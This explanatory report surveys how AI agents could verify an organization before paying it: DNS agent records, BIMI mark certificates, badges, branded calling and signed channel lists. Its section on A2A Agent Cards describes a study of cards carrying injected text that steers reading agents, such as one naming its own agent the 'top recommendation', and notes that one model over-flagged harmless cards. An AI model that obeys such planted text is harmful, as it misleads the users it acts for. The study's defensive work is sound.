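DNSid also lets organizations run agents under meaningless domain names to protect their privacy. Finding the person or company behind such a name may require help from a registrar or a court. That may be acceptable to an auditor, but an agent with a bill due on 20 December needs to identify the owner before it pays.

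### Smaller proposals

DNS-AID is mainly a way to find an organization's agents. Infoblox first developed it, and the Linux Foundation (2026) launched it as an open-source project in May. According to Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*, each agent gets a record under a name such as _chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com. A visitor can look up an agent by name, search by capability, or browse the domain's index of agents. The records use existing DNS types, and DNSSEC protects them.

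Verisign, which operates .com, wants to put the essential facts about an agent in one DNS record. *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*, by Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, describes two new record types. An AIDISCA record contains an agent's protocol, general capabilities and endpoint, and a reference to its certificate. An AIINDEX record lists the names under which a domain publishes AIDISCA records. An agent that knew only the domain northfieldwater.example could use AIINDEX to find the billing agent and AIDISCA to connect to it. Verisign calls the two types DNS-Based Agent Naming, or DAN.

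Agent Identity and Discovery (AID) puts an endpoint's address in a DNS TXT record, which can also include a public key. Agent Community's *PKA as External Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how a visitor uses the key in an earlier version of the format. The visitor sends the server 32 random bytes. The server signs them with the address and the time, and the visitor checks the signature using the key from the DNS record. The signature must be no more than 300 seconds old, and an impostor can't reuse an earlier signature because the bytes are new each time.

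This challenge would catch some attacks that an ordinary HTTPS check misses. A stranger who took over an abandoned page at pay.northfieldwater.example could get a valid certificate for that address. But if the utility had published a key for that host, the stranger would fail the challenge because they wouldn't have the matching private key.

*ApertoID* (Ferro, 2026) copies the design of email authentication. It proposes one DNS record for each agent, with the agent's address, public key and expiry date. In another record, similar to a DMARC policy, the organization asks others to reject agents that fail the check, flag them or do nothing. Ferro designed the system mainly for websites that receive requests from agents, but a visiting agent could also use the records to check whether the organization lists an endpoint. The agent would need a companion standard for signed messages to confirm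 that the program at that address holds the matching private key.

Groundmark is the only one of these smaller proposals that includes a check on the organization behind the domain. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, an agent signs its requests with a key listed in a DNSSEC-protected TXT record. An identity service then confirms the details of the agent's operator and must disclose how it checked them. Groundmark is also designed around agents that make requests, so it would help a customer's agent only if the utility's agent signed its replies the same way.

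| Proposal | What a successful check proves | What the visitor has to consult | Registry or log | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | The domain's controller registered this agent and declared a version | Up to three kinds of DNS record, the agent's card and a log | Registration authority and log | Linux Foundation project |
| DNSid | A named domain accepts responsibility for this agent | One TXT record, two keys, a status page and a log | Log, but no central registry | Draft |
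| DNS-AID | The domain lists this endpoint | Service and certificate records, sometimes other files | None required | Linux Foundation project |
| DAN | The domain lists this endpoint and its certificate | One record, or an index first | None | Draft |
| ApertoID | The domain lists this agent | Two TXT records | None | Draft |
| AID | The server holds the key that the domain published | One TXT record and a challenge | None | Software in six programming languages |
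| Groundmark | The agent holds the domain's key, and a service has checked its operator | One TXT record and an identity service | Identity service, but no central registry | Two drafts |

### Verisign's estimate of message size

Putting everything about an agent in one record saves time only if the record fits in one DNS reply. Operators aim to keep replies within 1,232 bytes, because longer ones may be split in transit or need a slower connection. In *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026) estimated that a reply describing an agent would take 1,026 bytes, about 83% of that limit.

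Few public agents publish the necessary details, so the researchers used stand-ins. They measured the length of 119,757 web addresses that programs use to reach online services, and extracted the names of tools from the source code of MCP servers. They then added up the parts:

108 + (19 × 26) + 7 + 296 + 35 + 86 = 1,026 bytes

The first number is the 90th-percentile length of an endpoint address in the sample. The term in brackets represents 19 tools with 26-character names, and both of those figures are also 90th percentiles. The protocol's name takes 7 bytes, a DNSSEC signature 296 and the certificate reference 35. The remaining 86 bytes are for the DNS message itself.

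These choices are mostly cautious. Few servers have both unusually many tools and unusually long names, and many domains use shorter DNSSEC signatures. With the other parts unchanged, the limit leaves room for 700 bytes of tool names. Tool names took up no more than 572 bytes for 95% of servers, but 1,918 bytes at the 99th percentile, so a small share of agents would need a shorter description or a longer reply. The researchers found tool declarations in only 21.7% of the 62,739 servers they examined, and future agents may differ from all of them. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers can also be much longer.

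The estimate supports the claim that a single record is practical. It doesn't test speed or security, and a record for northfieldwater-billpay.example would fit just as well. All four researchers work at Verisign, which has a commercial interest in agents relying on the DNS.

### Weaknesses

These records alone don't identify the utility. The attacker in the $50,000 example could register the lookalike domain with ANS, sign its DNS records and pass at Gold. An ANS registration can include a Legal Entity Identifier or a certificate that names the organization, but it's valid without either. Ihsanullah relies on outside registers and the visitor's own rules to determine whether an organization is legitimate. A visiting agent must therefore match the domain to the organization before these records can help. The log would at least let Northfield Water search for registrations that resemble its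 name.

Most of the proposals also work best with DNSSEC, which few domains use. Without it, an attacker who can forge DNS answers could replace Northfield Water's DNSid record with one validly signed by a different organization, and the visitor would find nothing wrong with the signature. Ferro compares ApertoID's protection without DNSSEC to that of the email standards SPF and DKIM. Ordinary HTTPS certificates still protect the connection, but the new records then add less than their designers intended.

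A thief who takes over the utility's account at its registrar can publish all of these records, and ANS might even help. If a different operator registers an agent at a name that already has one, the authority must revoke the earlier registration. After a theft, this rule would cancel the utility's genuine registration, though it makes sense after a sale. The log would record the change, so an agent that remembered the earlier operator would have a reason to stop and ask.

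ANS also depends on the honesty of the registration authority and the log's operator, which may be the same company. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that such a company, if compromised, could forge registrations with no independent check. They propose publishing the log's root digest on an outside ledger, which would expose any attempt to rewrite old entries but would not expose false new ones.

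None of these checks shows that an agent has permission for a particular deal, which was the problem for Beacon, the pump manufacturer in Infoblox's story. The April ANS specification limits the registration authority to establishing who the agent is, and a separate token has to carry any permission from a person, although Riley (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation extends DNS to AI agents with new Agent Name Service* that ANS can confirm what an agent "has permission to do".

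The software is also immature. In June, a Cloud Security Alliance review found that the reference implementation of ANS used mock cryptography for demonstration, according to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*. Mock cryptography imitates the steps of a real check without providing its protection. This is a fault in the sample code, not the design, but a company that copied the code into a working service could accept forged registrations.

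### Where the proposals stand

In July 2026 the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group called Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN). According to the IETF's minutes, one participant argued that the group logically had to define trust before it defined discovery.

The group's approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), last updated on 22 October, doesn't follow that order. It covers how a client finds basic public information about agents, such as how to reach them and which protocol they use. The group must protect this information from tampering, but managing agents' identities and evaluating trust are outside its scope for now. The group will consider the DNS as a basis, without committing to any existing proposal.

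The IETF approved DAWN's charter only weeks before its meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, so DAWN is still at an early stage and none of these proposals is an IETF standard. Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. The April version of ANS was due to expire on 15 October, and DNSid's June version expires on 31 December. *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026), a version of Verisign's proposal, expires on 7 December.

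ANS has more support outside the IETF. The Linux Foundation formally launched it as a project on 10 November, with a technical steering committee and 11 named backers. CircleID lists Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among them. Infoblox also backs DNS-AID. An organization can publish both ANS and DNS-AID records without conflict. DNSid has moved to Known, a company that Identity Digital spun off in September.

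A small utility probably publishes none of these records yet. Under DNSid's rules, a missing record means only that the visitor has found no statement about an agent at that name. The user's agent would then have to rely on the payment page or phone number that Northfield Water lists on its own website.

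## Verified logos and account badges

A small utility that publishes no records for agents may still have a logo beside its emails or a checkmark on its social media account. Both are verified marks, meaning logos or badges that appear only after an issuer or platform has checked who is using them. A domain check can show that an email came from northfieldwater.example, but a scammer's lookalike domain also passes this kind of check. A verified mark can show that someone has also checked whether the domain's holder has the right to use Northfield Water's name and logo.

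How much an agent can learn from a verified logo or account badge depends on what the issuer checked and on whether the agent can examine the evidence behind it or sees only an image.

### How a logo gets beside an email

Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) lets an organization publish the logo it wants mail services to display beside its messages. Blank, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI)*, a draft specification, build the system on DMARC, the check that ties an email to the domain in its "From" address. For Northfield Water it would work like this:

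1. The utility sets its DMARC policy to "quarantine" or "reject" for all of its mail. A policy of "none", even for subdomains alone, disqualifies it.
2. It buys a mark certificate, which contains the logo and ties it to the utility's domain.
3. It publishes a DNS record with the addresses of the logo and the certificate.
4. When an email arrives, the receiving mail service confirms that it passes DMARC, looks up the record and checks the certificate.
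5. If everything matches, the mail service decides whether to display the logo.

The DNS record is short:

```
default._bimi.northfieldwater.example  TXT
    "v=BIMI1; l=https://northfieldwater.example/logo.svg;
     a=https://northfieldwater.example/mark.pem"
```

The draft makes the certificate optional. Without one, a scammer could still publish a technically valid record with Northfield Water's logo under northfieldwater-billpay.example. Blank and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to mail services to verify logos or judge senders' reputations. According to Sectigo's *What Is BIMI and How Does It Strengthen Inbox Security?*, Gmail may also weigh a sender's reputation, so even a sender with a certificate may not get its logo displayed. An agent therefore can't infer much from a missing logo.

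### Two kinds of mark certificate

A Verified Mark Certificate (VMC) usually depends on a registered trademark. BIMI Group's *Minimum Security Requirements for Issuance of Verified Mark Certificates* (2023) requires the certificate authority (CA) to confirm the applicant's legal identity and control of the domain, much as it would for an EV certificate. The CA must then find the trademark in an official database, confirm that the applicant owns it or has the owner's permission, and compare the submitted logo with the registered one, including the colors. A government body can use an official emblem instead, so a city-run water department might not need a trademark.

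An organization can get a Common Mark Certificate (CMC) for a logo based on prior use. Under the 2023 rules, the logo had to be on the applicant's website at the time of the check. A dated copy of a web page on archive.org also had to show the logo at least 12 months earlier on a domain the applicant now controlled. An applicant could also get a CMC for a modified version of a registered trademark, with up to 49% of the design removed.

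The rules have since changed. Lilley (2025) reports that a January 2025 revision altered the evidence of prior use for CMCs and the trademark checks for VMCs. BIMI Group's *Supporting Documents* dates the current version to June 2026.

Prior use is weaker evidence than a trademark because it shows only that a logo has been on a website for a year, not that the applicant has a better claim to it than anyone else. A scammer could put Northfield Water's logo on a lookalike site and wait. Buying a domain that the utility had let lapse might be quicker, since the archive would already hold old pages with the genuine logo. Either way, the scammer would have to pass the identity checks as some registered organization, which the certificate would name. An agent could notice the mismatch by reading that name, which a person wouldn't see if shown only the logo.

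Google (2024) announced that Gmail would display the logos of senders with a Common Mark Certificate (CMC), but not the blue checkmark that senders with a Verified Mark Certificate (VMC) get.

### Issuers, prices and support

BIMI Group's *Mark Certificate Issuer Information* lists three issuers: DigiCert, GlobalSign and SSL.com. Sectigo also sells both kinds of certificate. BIMI Group doesn't approve issuers. Each mail service decides which issuers to accept, so a certificate that works in one inbox may not work in another.

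A VMC costs between $749 and $1,550 a year, according to CaptainDNS's *Gmail Verified vs Google Verified* (2026). Rijo reported in October that GlobalSign customers in three regions could get mark certificates together with tools for setting up DMARC (*EasyDMARC and GMO GlobalSign tie DMARC enforcement to inbox brand logos*, 2026). Many organizations would need both, because most domains don't enforce a DMARC policy and so can't qualify for BIMI.

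Mail services also differ in what they require before displaying a logo. Gmail requires the sender to have a certificate, according to Google's setup instructions. According to an older BIMI Group page, Yahoo and Fastmail accepted logos that senders had published themselves. The same logo could therefore reflect a trademark check in one inbox and only a DNS record in another. The Japanese internet provider IIJ added BIMI logos to its webmail in December 2025 and describes itself in *国内プロバイダ初、WebメールのBIMI表示対応* (2026) as the first Japanese provider whose webmail distinguishes between VMCs and CMCs.

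### The forged UPS email

Google introduced the checkmark in May 2023. *Expanding upon Gmail security with BIMI* (2023) explained that the checkmark would help users tell legitimate senders from impersonators. Less than a month later, Chris Plummer, a security architect in New Hampshire, received a forged UPS email with a checkmark, SC Media reported. Google at first rejected his report.

An attacker got Gmail to show UPS's logo and a checkmark on a forged email without faking the logo or its certificate, because the email passed as a message from ups.com. Valimail's *How an SPF Upgrade Attack Spoofed an Email* traces the failure to SPF, the list of servers allowed to send email for a domain. A large hosting provider handled email for ups.com, and the attacker had opened an account with the same provider. Mail the attacker sent through the provider's shared servers therefore came from servers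 UPS had authorized. DMARC requires only SPF or DKIM to pass, so the forged email also passed DMARC, and Gmail added the logo and checkmark.

CyberScoop reported that another researcher, Jonathan Rudenberg, reproduced the problem by sending forged email through Microsoft 365. Google responded by requiring DKIM for the checkmark, so a message needs a digital signature for the sender's domain. An attacker can't get that signature just by sharing a server with the real company.

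The BIMI draft still doesn't require DKIM. Blank and colleagues explain that requiring it might be too demanding for senders that rely on SPF alone, and they let each mail service decide how much weight to give a missing signature. An agent about to pay a bill can be stricter and ignore the logo on any message without a valid DKIM signature.

### Reading the certificate instead of the picture

Gmail places its checkmark beside the sender's name, outside the message body. But a scammer can draw an identical checkmark inside the message, add a checkmark character to the sender's name, or paste a badge onto a web page. An agent that works from screenshots has to distinguish what Gmail displays from what the sender added. ScamWorld included fake security seals on websites, but not copied checkmarks in an inbox.

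Google's *Learn about verified emails* tells users to point to the checkmark to find information about the sender's domain. An agent with access to the underlying data can go further and check the certificate:

1. It takes the domain from the "From" address and confirms that the message passed DMARC and DKIM.
2. It looks up that domain's BIMI record and downloads the certificate.
3. It confirms that a CA it trusts for this purpose issued the certificate, and that the certificate hasn't expired or been revoked.
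4. It confirms that the certificate covers the domain.
5. It reads the names of the organization and the issuer, the logo, and, in a VMC based on a trademark, the registration number.

The domain has to match because anybody can download the certificate. A web server uses its private key to prove that its certificate belongs to it, but according to BIMI Group's rules, a VMC's key pair is unused. A scammer could therefore link the BIMI record of northfieldwater-billpay.example to the utility's genuine certificate. That certificate covers only northfieldwater.example, so an agent that compared the domains would reject it. Checking only the logo in the certificate wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because the logo is the utility's real one.

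An agent that reads email after delivery can't repeat all of these checks. SPF depends on which server delivered the message, so the agent has to rely on the result the user's mail service recorded in the message's headers. A scammer can add false results before sending, so the agent should accept only results from the user's own mail service. Blank and colleagues list as an open question whether a mail program can validate BIMI directly.

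Even without an email, an agent that wants to know who runs a domain can look up the domain's BIMI record and read the organization's legal details in the certificate, as it would with an EV certificate. The three issuers on BIMI Group's list also record their certificates in a public log that DigiCert runs, which an agent could search for the utility's name.

### When two organizations hold the same mark

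A trademark gives its owner rights to a name or logo for particular goods or services in a particular territory. According to *TMEP / Application Requirements*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual, registering a mark on the main US register creates a legal presumption that the registrant owns it and has the exclusive right to use it. That right covers only the goods or services in the registration, so a different company may hold the same name for something else.

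Suppose the Ohio utility registers the words "Northfield Water" as a trademark for supplying water (class 39 in the international trademark classification), and a bottling company registers the same words for mineral water (class 32). Each company could get a VMC for its own domain, and Gmail could put a blue checkmark beside each one's email. Both checkmarks would be correct, but only the utility could be owed $84.20 for the user's water bill.

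Under the 2023 rules for VMCs, the CA checks a trademark's owner and appearance, but the list of checks doesn't include comparing the applicant's business with the trademark's class. An agent can make that comparison itself by looking up the registration number in the trademark office's records, which list the goods and services. This would distinguish the utility from the bottler, but not two water utilities that had registered the same name in different countries. To tell those apart, the agent would again need the user's address.

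When two utilities in the same country share a name, a checkmark can lead an agent to the wrong one. If the Oregon company had registered "Northfield Water" first, the US trademark office would probably refuse the Ohio company's application to register it for the same service. The Oregon company could then have a checkmark while the Ohio company, equally genuine, had none. An agent that relied on the checkmark to choose between them would send the Ohio customer's money to Oregon.

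A scammer might also register a trademark. MakeUseOf points out that registration takes only weeks in some jurisdictions and that a spoof domain can still earn Gmail's checkmark. *Validation Requirements and Installation Process for Mark Certificates*, a guide from SSL.com, allows trademarks from any office in the World Intellectual Property Organization's directory. Some of these offices, including the EU's, refuse an application over an earlier mark only if that mark's owner objects, and a small American utility is unlikely to monitor applications abroad.

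This would cost the scammer more than an ordinary lookalike domain, and the CA would have to verify a real organization and a real representative. The result could be an accurate certificate for the wrong company, as with Ian Carroll's "Stripe, Inc". An agent could catch this by comparing registration numbers.

### Account badges and business profiles

Social media platforms usually decide who gets a badge, display it themselves, and publish no certificate that an agent could check independently. The agent has to rely on the platform's rules, which can change suddenly.

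Twitter began giving blue checkmarks to well-known accounts in 2009, after checking who ran them. On November 9, 2022, it started selling the same checkmark for $7.99 a month without verifying buyers' identities. The next day, an account called @EliLillyandCo, with a blue checkmark and the logo of the insulin maker Eli Lilly, posted "We are excited to announce insulin is free now." Eli Lilly apologized from its real account, @LillyPad, to people who had seen the message. Twitter suspended sales of the checkmark a day later.

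The impostor got a real checkmark by buying a subscription, which was all that a new checkmark indicated by then. Older checkmarks did reflect an identity check, but they looked the same as new ones until a reader clicked on them. A rule to trust accounts with a blue checkmark would have been reasonable for an agent on November 8 but dangerous on November 10, even though the agent's software hadn't changed.

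In a survey of 299 Americans for *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023), more than half misunderstood the new requirements for Twitter's blue checkmark. Over 80% misunderstood the gold and gray checkmarks, which the company had introduced for businesses and governments. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, in part because it considered the paid blue checkmark deceptive.

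An agent that relies on a badge therefore needs to know its type and what the platform currently requires for it. The agent should also get the account name from the organization's own website where possible. A genuine Northfield Water account with no badge is a better place to ask about a bill than a badged account the utility has never mentioned.

Some platforms tie an account to a domain. On Bluesky, for example, an organization can use its domain as its account name after adding a DNS record or placing a file on its website. An agent can check the record or file itself without relying on Bluesky's assessment of the account, but it still needs a reason to trust the domain.

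Business profiles add to the confusion because one company may run several unrelated badge programs. CaptainDNS explains that Google's badges in Search, Maps, YouTube and local ads come from separate procedures, none of which leads to a Gmail checkmark. Nearly a third of the BIMI queries on its site come from people who confuse the checkmark with the badge on a Google business profile. An agent could make the same mistake if it recorded only that a company was "verified by Google". The badge on a business profile doesn't involve the trademark and email-domain checks behind a Gmail checkmark.

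### Branded calling

Phone calls have their own version of a verified mark. Under a US system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs data about each call, including the calling number, the number called and the time. It also assigns the call one of three levels based on what it knows. At level A, it knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the calling number. At level B, it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. At level C, it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature before the phone rings.

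Level A doesn't identify a business to the person answering. A scammer can rent a phone number and be entitled to call from it. Branded calling adds a name and logo, and sometimes a reason for the call, which a vetting company or phone company has checked. If the user's phone displays "Northfield Water" through branded calling, that is evidence that someone approved the name for that number. It doesn't show that the caller's request is legitimate. A genuine call may also lack the name and logo, because older telephone equipment can't carry the signed data.

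An agent needs the utility's phone number before it can call. If it dials a scammer's number from an AI summary, the only signed data will describe the user's own outgoing call. The IETF has worked on an extension in which the answering side also signs data. This would help show that the call reached the number the agent dialed, but a scammer who really holds that number could pass this check.

A number saved from an earlier branded call is better evidence than a search result, although many companies call from lines that don't accept return calls. For a first call, the agent needs a number that Northfield Water has published as its own.

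## Signed lists of official channels

Many organizations already publish their phone numbers and account names in machine-readable form, but usually without a signature. A signed list would be the most direct way for an agent to check whether the organization lists a channel as official, which is the fourth question it has to settle before paying.

### Contact details in a page's code

Websites usually label such details with schema.org, a vocabulary that search engine companies launched in 2011. Northfield Water can use it to describe itself as an Organization, with its support number under "contactPoint" and its social media accounts under "sameAs". Most sites write this data in a text format called JSON-LD and put it in the page's code, where visitors don't see it.

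W3Techs (2026) found JSON-LD on 52.9% of websites in February. Web Almanac's *Structured data* (2024) found it on 41% of pages, up from 34% in 2022. But sites also use JSON-LD for products, recipes and news articles, so neither figure measures how many sites list a support number or whether those numbers are correct.

The terms are also loosely defined. The type of a contact point is free text, so one utility may write "billing support" and another "payments". The sameAs term covers any page that identifies the organization, including a Wikipedia article about it, so a sameAs link doesn't mean that the organization has authorized the page to take payments from its customers.

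Anyone who runs a website can add Organization data to it. A scammer's page can name Northfield Water, give its real web address and add a false phone number. An agent should use this data only when it comes from a domain it has already matched to the utility.

Even there, the hidden data may differ from the visible page. *Heuristics for publishing dynamic content as structured data with schema.org* (2018) reports that spammers once filled hidden page descriptions with misleading text, and search engines responded by penalizing sites whose descriptions didn't match their content. Honest sites can have mismatches too, for example if staff update the visible number but not the copy in the code.

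### ads.txt, trust.txt and security.txt

Some organizations also publish short text files at fixed addresses on their websites. One such file, ads.txt, lists the companies that may sell a site's advertising space. The trade group IAB Tech Lab introduced it in 2017 because fraudsters were selling space that they falsely claimed belonged to well-known sites. The advertising industry treats the file as a complete list of authorized sellers, so buyers can reject an offer from a company that isn't on it. A site that sells no advertising can publish a dummy entry to show that it has no authorized sellers.

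A group called JournalList developed trust.txt, a file where a news publisher lists the other sites it controls, its social media accounts and the associations it belongs to. An association can list its members in its own file, so software can check a membership in both files.

A security.txt file lists where to report security flaws. Under the IETF's 2022 specification, every file must have an expiry date, preferably less than a year ahead. The IETF also recommends signing the file, but leaves readers to decide whether they trust the key.

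None of these files has a field for a page where customers pay their bills, but they show that organizations can publish lists for software to read and that an industry can agree on what a missing entry means.

### What a signature adds to HTTPS

An agent can use HTTPS to confirm that a list came from northfieldwater.example only if it downloads the list directly from that site. A search engine that quotes the support number can change the number, and a directory that stores a copy of the list can change the list, by mistake or on purpose.

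A signature stays with the list, so an agent that gets a copy from a search engine can check it with the utility's public key and detect any change. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) notes that anyone who checks the same data with the same key gets the same result, and that software can do the check locally once it has all the keys.

Scammers can copy a signed list too. If the owner of northfieldwater-billpay.example puts the utility's genuine list on the fake site, the signature will still be valid. An agent that follows the list will go to pay.northfieldwater.example and pay the right company, but one that takes the valid signature as proof that the site displaying it is genuine will pay the scammer.

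### Signing Northfield Water's list

No standard defines a file quite like the one below, and its field names are invented, but it contains what an agent would need:

```
{
  "publisher": "northfieldwater.example",
  "number": 42,
  "issued": "2026-12-01",
  "expires": "2026-12-31",
  "channels": [
    {"use": "support", "phone": "+1-614-555-0142"},
    {"use": "payment",
     "url": "https://pay.northfieldwater.example/"}
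  ],
  "complete_for": ["payment"],
  "status": "https://northfieldwater.example/list-status",
  "key": "https://northfieldwater.example/keys#2026-a",
  "signature": "(signature value)"
}
```

The utility and the agent would use it like this:

1. The utility's software leaves out the signature field and puts the rest into a fixed form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces. Otherwise two programs could write the same data differently and get different digests.
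2. The software signs the result with the utility's private key and adds the signature to the file.
3. The agent receives the file, removes the signature and rebuilds the fixed form.
4. The agent gets the public key from northfieldwater.example, or uses one it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
5. The agent confirms that the list and the key haven't expired, and checks the status page in case the utility has withdrawn the list.
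6. The agent compares the payment page it was about to use with the addresses in the list.

The first four steps follow the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which defines a signature for Agent Cards, the files that describe an organization's agents and their endpoints. The fixed form is easy to get wrong because A2A requires a program to distinguish an optional field that the organization set to "false", which goes into the signed text, from one it left out, which doesn't. If the utility's software and the agent's software handle this differently, a genuine signature will fail verification.

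The agent must also check where the key comes from. An A2A signature can include the key's web address, and the specification's checking steps don't require that address to be on the organization's own domain. In the specification's sample card, which uses placeholder names, the company's website is www.examplegeoservices.com, but the signature points to a key at example.com. If a real card were set up this way, a valid signature would show only that whoever controls the key at example.com signed the card, not that the named company did. An agent paying Northfield Water should accept only a key from the domain it has already matched to the utility, or one that the utility vouches for on that domain.

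### Verifiable Credentials and domain linkage

W3C's Verifiable Credentials format could hold the same list. A credential identifies its issuer and subject, contains claims about the subject, and can include validity dates and a link for checking whether the issuer has revoked it. The issuer and the subject can be different, so a state regulator could sign a credential that gives Northfield Water's official domain. That would help an agent find the right domain, which the utility's own signature can't do. But somebody would still have to define terms such as "official payment page", which the W3C standard doesn't cover.

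Issuers often identify themselves with a decentralized identifier (DID). *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes DIDs as identifiers that an organization can create and manage without a central identity provider. Software looks up the DID to get a document containing the organization's public keys. A DID may be just a string of random-looking characters, so the agent still has to learn whose it is. Microsoft's documentation says a DID is less useful if the people dealing with an organization don't know who the DID belongs to.

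One solution is did:web, a type of DID that contains a domain name. The identifier did:web:northfieldwater.example leads to a file at a fixed address on the utility's website, and that file contains the keys.

For other types, Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DID Configuration* defines a file that links a DID to a website. An agent checks the link in four steps:

1. It downloads the file from a fixed address on northfieldwater.example and finds a credential naming the DID.
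2. It confirms that the credential also names northfieldwater.example.
3. It looks up the DID and gets the public keys.
4. It uses one of them to check the credential's signature.

The holder of the DID signs this credential about itself, which confused a participant on a W3C mailing list. Klomp (2023), in *Confusion regarding Domain linkage*, explained that the proof comes from the website and the DID pointing to each other. The website hosts a credential that points to the DID and is signed with the DID's key, and the DID's document points back to the website. If a stranger copied the file to another site, that site would not match the one named in the credential.

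The linkage is most useful when the DID's keys are stored somewhere other than the website. If Northfield Water uses did:web on its own domain, the linkage file and the keys are on the same site, so an intruder could replace both.

Microsoft's *Verify domain ownership to your decentralized identifier* shows that the company's Verified ID product generates the linkage file for customers to put on their websites. It is hard to gauge how widely the public uses these files. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *well-known-did-configuration* page names three organizations known to have published DID files on their sites, though the list is probably far from complete. Only the foundation itself has both the linkage file and a DID document.

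### Signed Agent Cards

An A2A Agent Card lists software endpoints, so it would help an agent contact Northfield Water's billing agent but not find a phone number. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 0.3 of A2A introduced signatures for these cards, and the protocol's software development kits include functions for signing cards and checking the signatures.

Signing is still optional. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a software framework that supports A2A, the organization and the visiting agent each have to turn it on separately. A utility could sign its card while most visiting agents never check the signature. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that A2A's assurance applies only where agents choose to sign. An attacker who can alter a card in transit can also delete its signature, and the visiting agent won't notice unless it has another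 reason to expect one.

Few organizations publish cards on the open web. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only six of 30 agent products supported A2A, and all six were enterprise platforms.

An authentic card can also contain text meant to manipulate the agent that reads it. Two reviewers judged 27 of the 310 cards suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included text telling other agents that its own agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain tasks. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correct signature wouldn't make such a card trustworthy.

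Nine language models were also tested on finding the 28 problem cards. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of them and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the harmless cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the harmless cards, which would have blocked many legitimate organizations. An agent that needs only the endpoint address can avoid much of this problem by extracting it with ordinary code, so the language model never reads the card's descriptions.

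### Merchant-signed offers

A list of channels can show that a payment page is official, but not that the user owes the amount it requests. Some payment protocols for agents address this by having the merchant sign each purchase. In the first version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the merchant signs the contents of the shopping cart, including the total, before the buyer approves it. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

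A utility could sign its bills the same way, covering the account number, amount, due date and payment page. To check the signature, the agent would need the utility's genuine public key, as it does for the list. If a thief used an employee's email account to demand a $400 "reconnection deposit", the demand would lack the signature. But if the utility's billing software added the charge by mistake, it would probably sign the bill anyway.

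Other payment protocols do less to prove who made an offer. In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, Jesus and Morrison describe x402, in which a server answers an agent's request with its payment terms, and the agent pays and repeats the request. In this basic exchange, the agent relies on the HTTPS connection to tie the terms to a domain.

For their April 2026 article, Jesus and Morrison used data from the 200,000 most visited domains, after Cloudflare had removed categories such as ad servers. Fewer than 15 sites had an MCP Server Card or an API Catalog, two formats for telling agents about a site's software endpoints. Since so few of the most visited sites publish these files, an agent is unlikely to find one on a local utility's site.

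### Proposals for shared records

Two research proposals come closer to a general list of channels. One, *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), proposes a small index that leads to a longer document called AgentFacts. This document is a signed Verifiable Credential that lists an agent's endpoints. An organization could host it anywhere, because visitors would check the signature instead of relying on the host.

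*BVI* (Pothapala, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a record for people who receive a call from someone claiming to be their bank. The record contains the organization's identifier, public key and authorized channels, a link to details such as its legal name, and a status of active, suspended or revoked. The researchers put these records on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Their software passed all 27 automated tests on a simulated network.

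BVI stores a digest of each channel instead of the phone number itself. An agent that found a number in a search result could compute its digest and look for a match, but it couldn't get a number by browsing the record. Pothapala and colleagues acknowledge that this gives limited secrecy, since someone could compute the digest of every possible phone number.

| Format | What it can list | Signature | Status in 2026 |
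|---|---|---|---|
| schema.org Organization data | Phone numbers, websites and accounts | None | Deployed |
| ads.txt | Sellers of a site's advertising space | None | Deployed |
| trust.txt | A publisher's sites, accounts and associations | None | Deployed by some news publishers |
| security.txt | Contacts for reporting security flaws | Optional | Specified and deployed |
| Verifiable Credentials | Any claim | Built in | W3C standard, without agreed terms for official channels |
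| Domain linkage file | DIDs that belong to a website's operator | Built in | Specified, and available in a Microsoft product |
| A2A Agent Card | An agent's endpoints | Optional | Deployed on enterprise platforms, rare on the open web |
| AP2 cart | One purchase | By the merchant | Specified |
| AgentFacts | An agent's endpoints | Built in | Proposed |
| BVI | Any channel, as a digest | Blockchain record | Proposed |

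### Checking the link from both ends

For some channels, an agent can get a second confirmation without any new format. If Northfield Water's website lists a social media account and the account's profile links back to the website, whoever controls each has acknowledged the other. Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, automates this check. When a user adds a website to their profile, Mastodon looks on that site for a link back to the profile labeled rel="me" and marks the website as verified if it finds one.

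Two-way confirmation stops an impostor who controls only the website or only the account. A fake Northfield Water account can link to the real website, but the website won't link back. A fake website can list the utility's real account to look respectable, but the account's profile will link to northfieldwater.example instead.

An impostor who controls both the website and the account can easily pass this check. The owner of northfieldwater-billpay.example can open a matching account and link the two in a few minutes. The links show only that the same party probably runs both, as the matching sender and link domains did in Litvak's phishing emails, so the agent has to start from a website or account it already trusts.

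The check can also fail after the utility has set everything up correctly. If the utility closes an old account but leaves the link on its website, and the platform lets someone else take the account name, the new holder can link back to the utility and pass. Someone who steals an account that is still in use passes without changing anything, because both links are already there.

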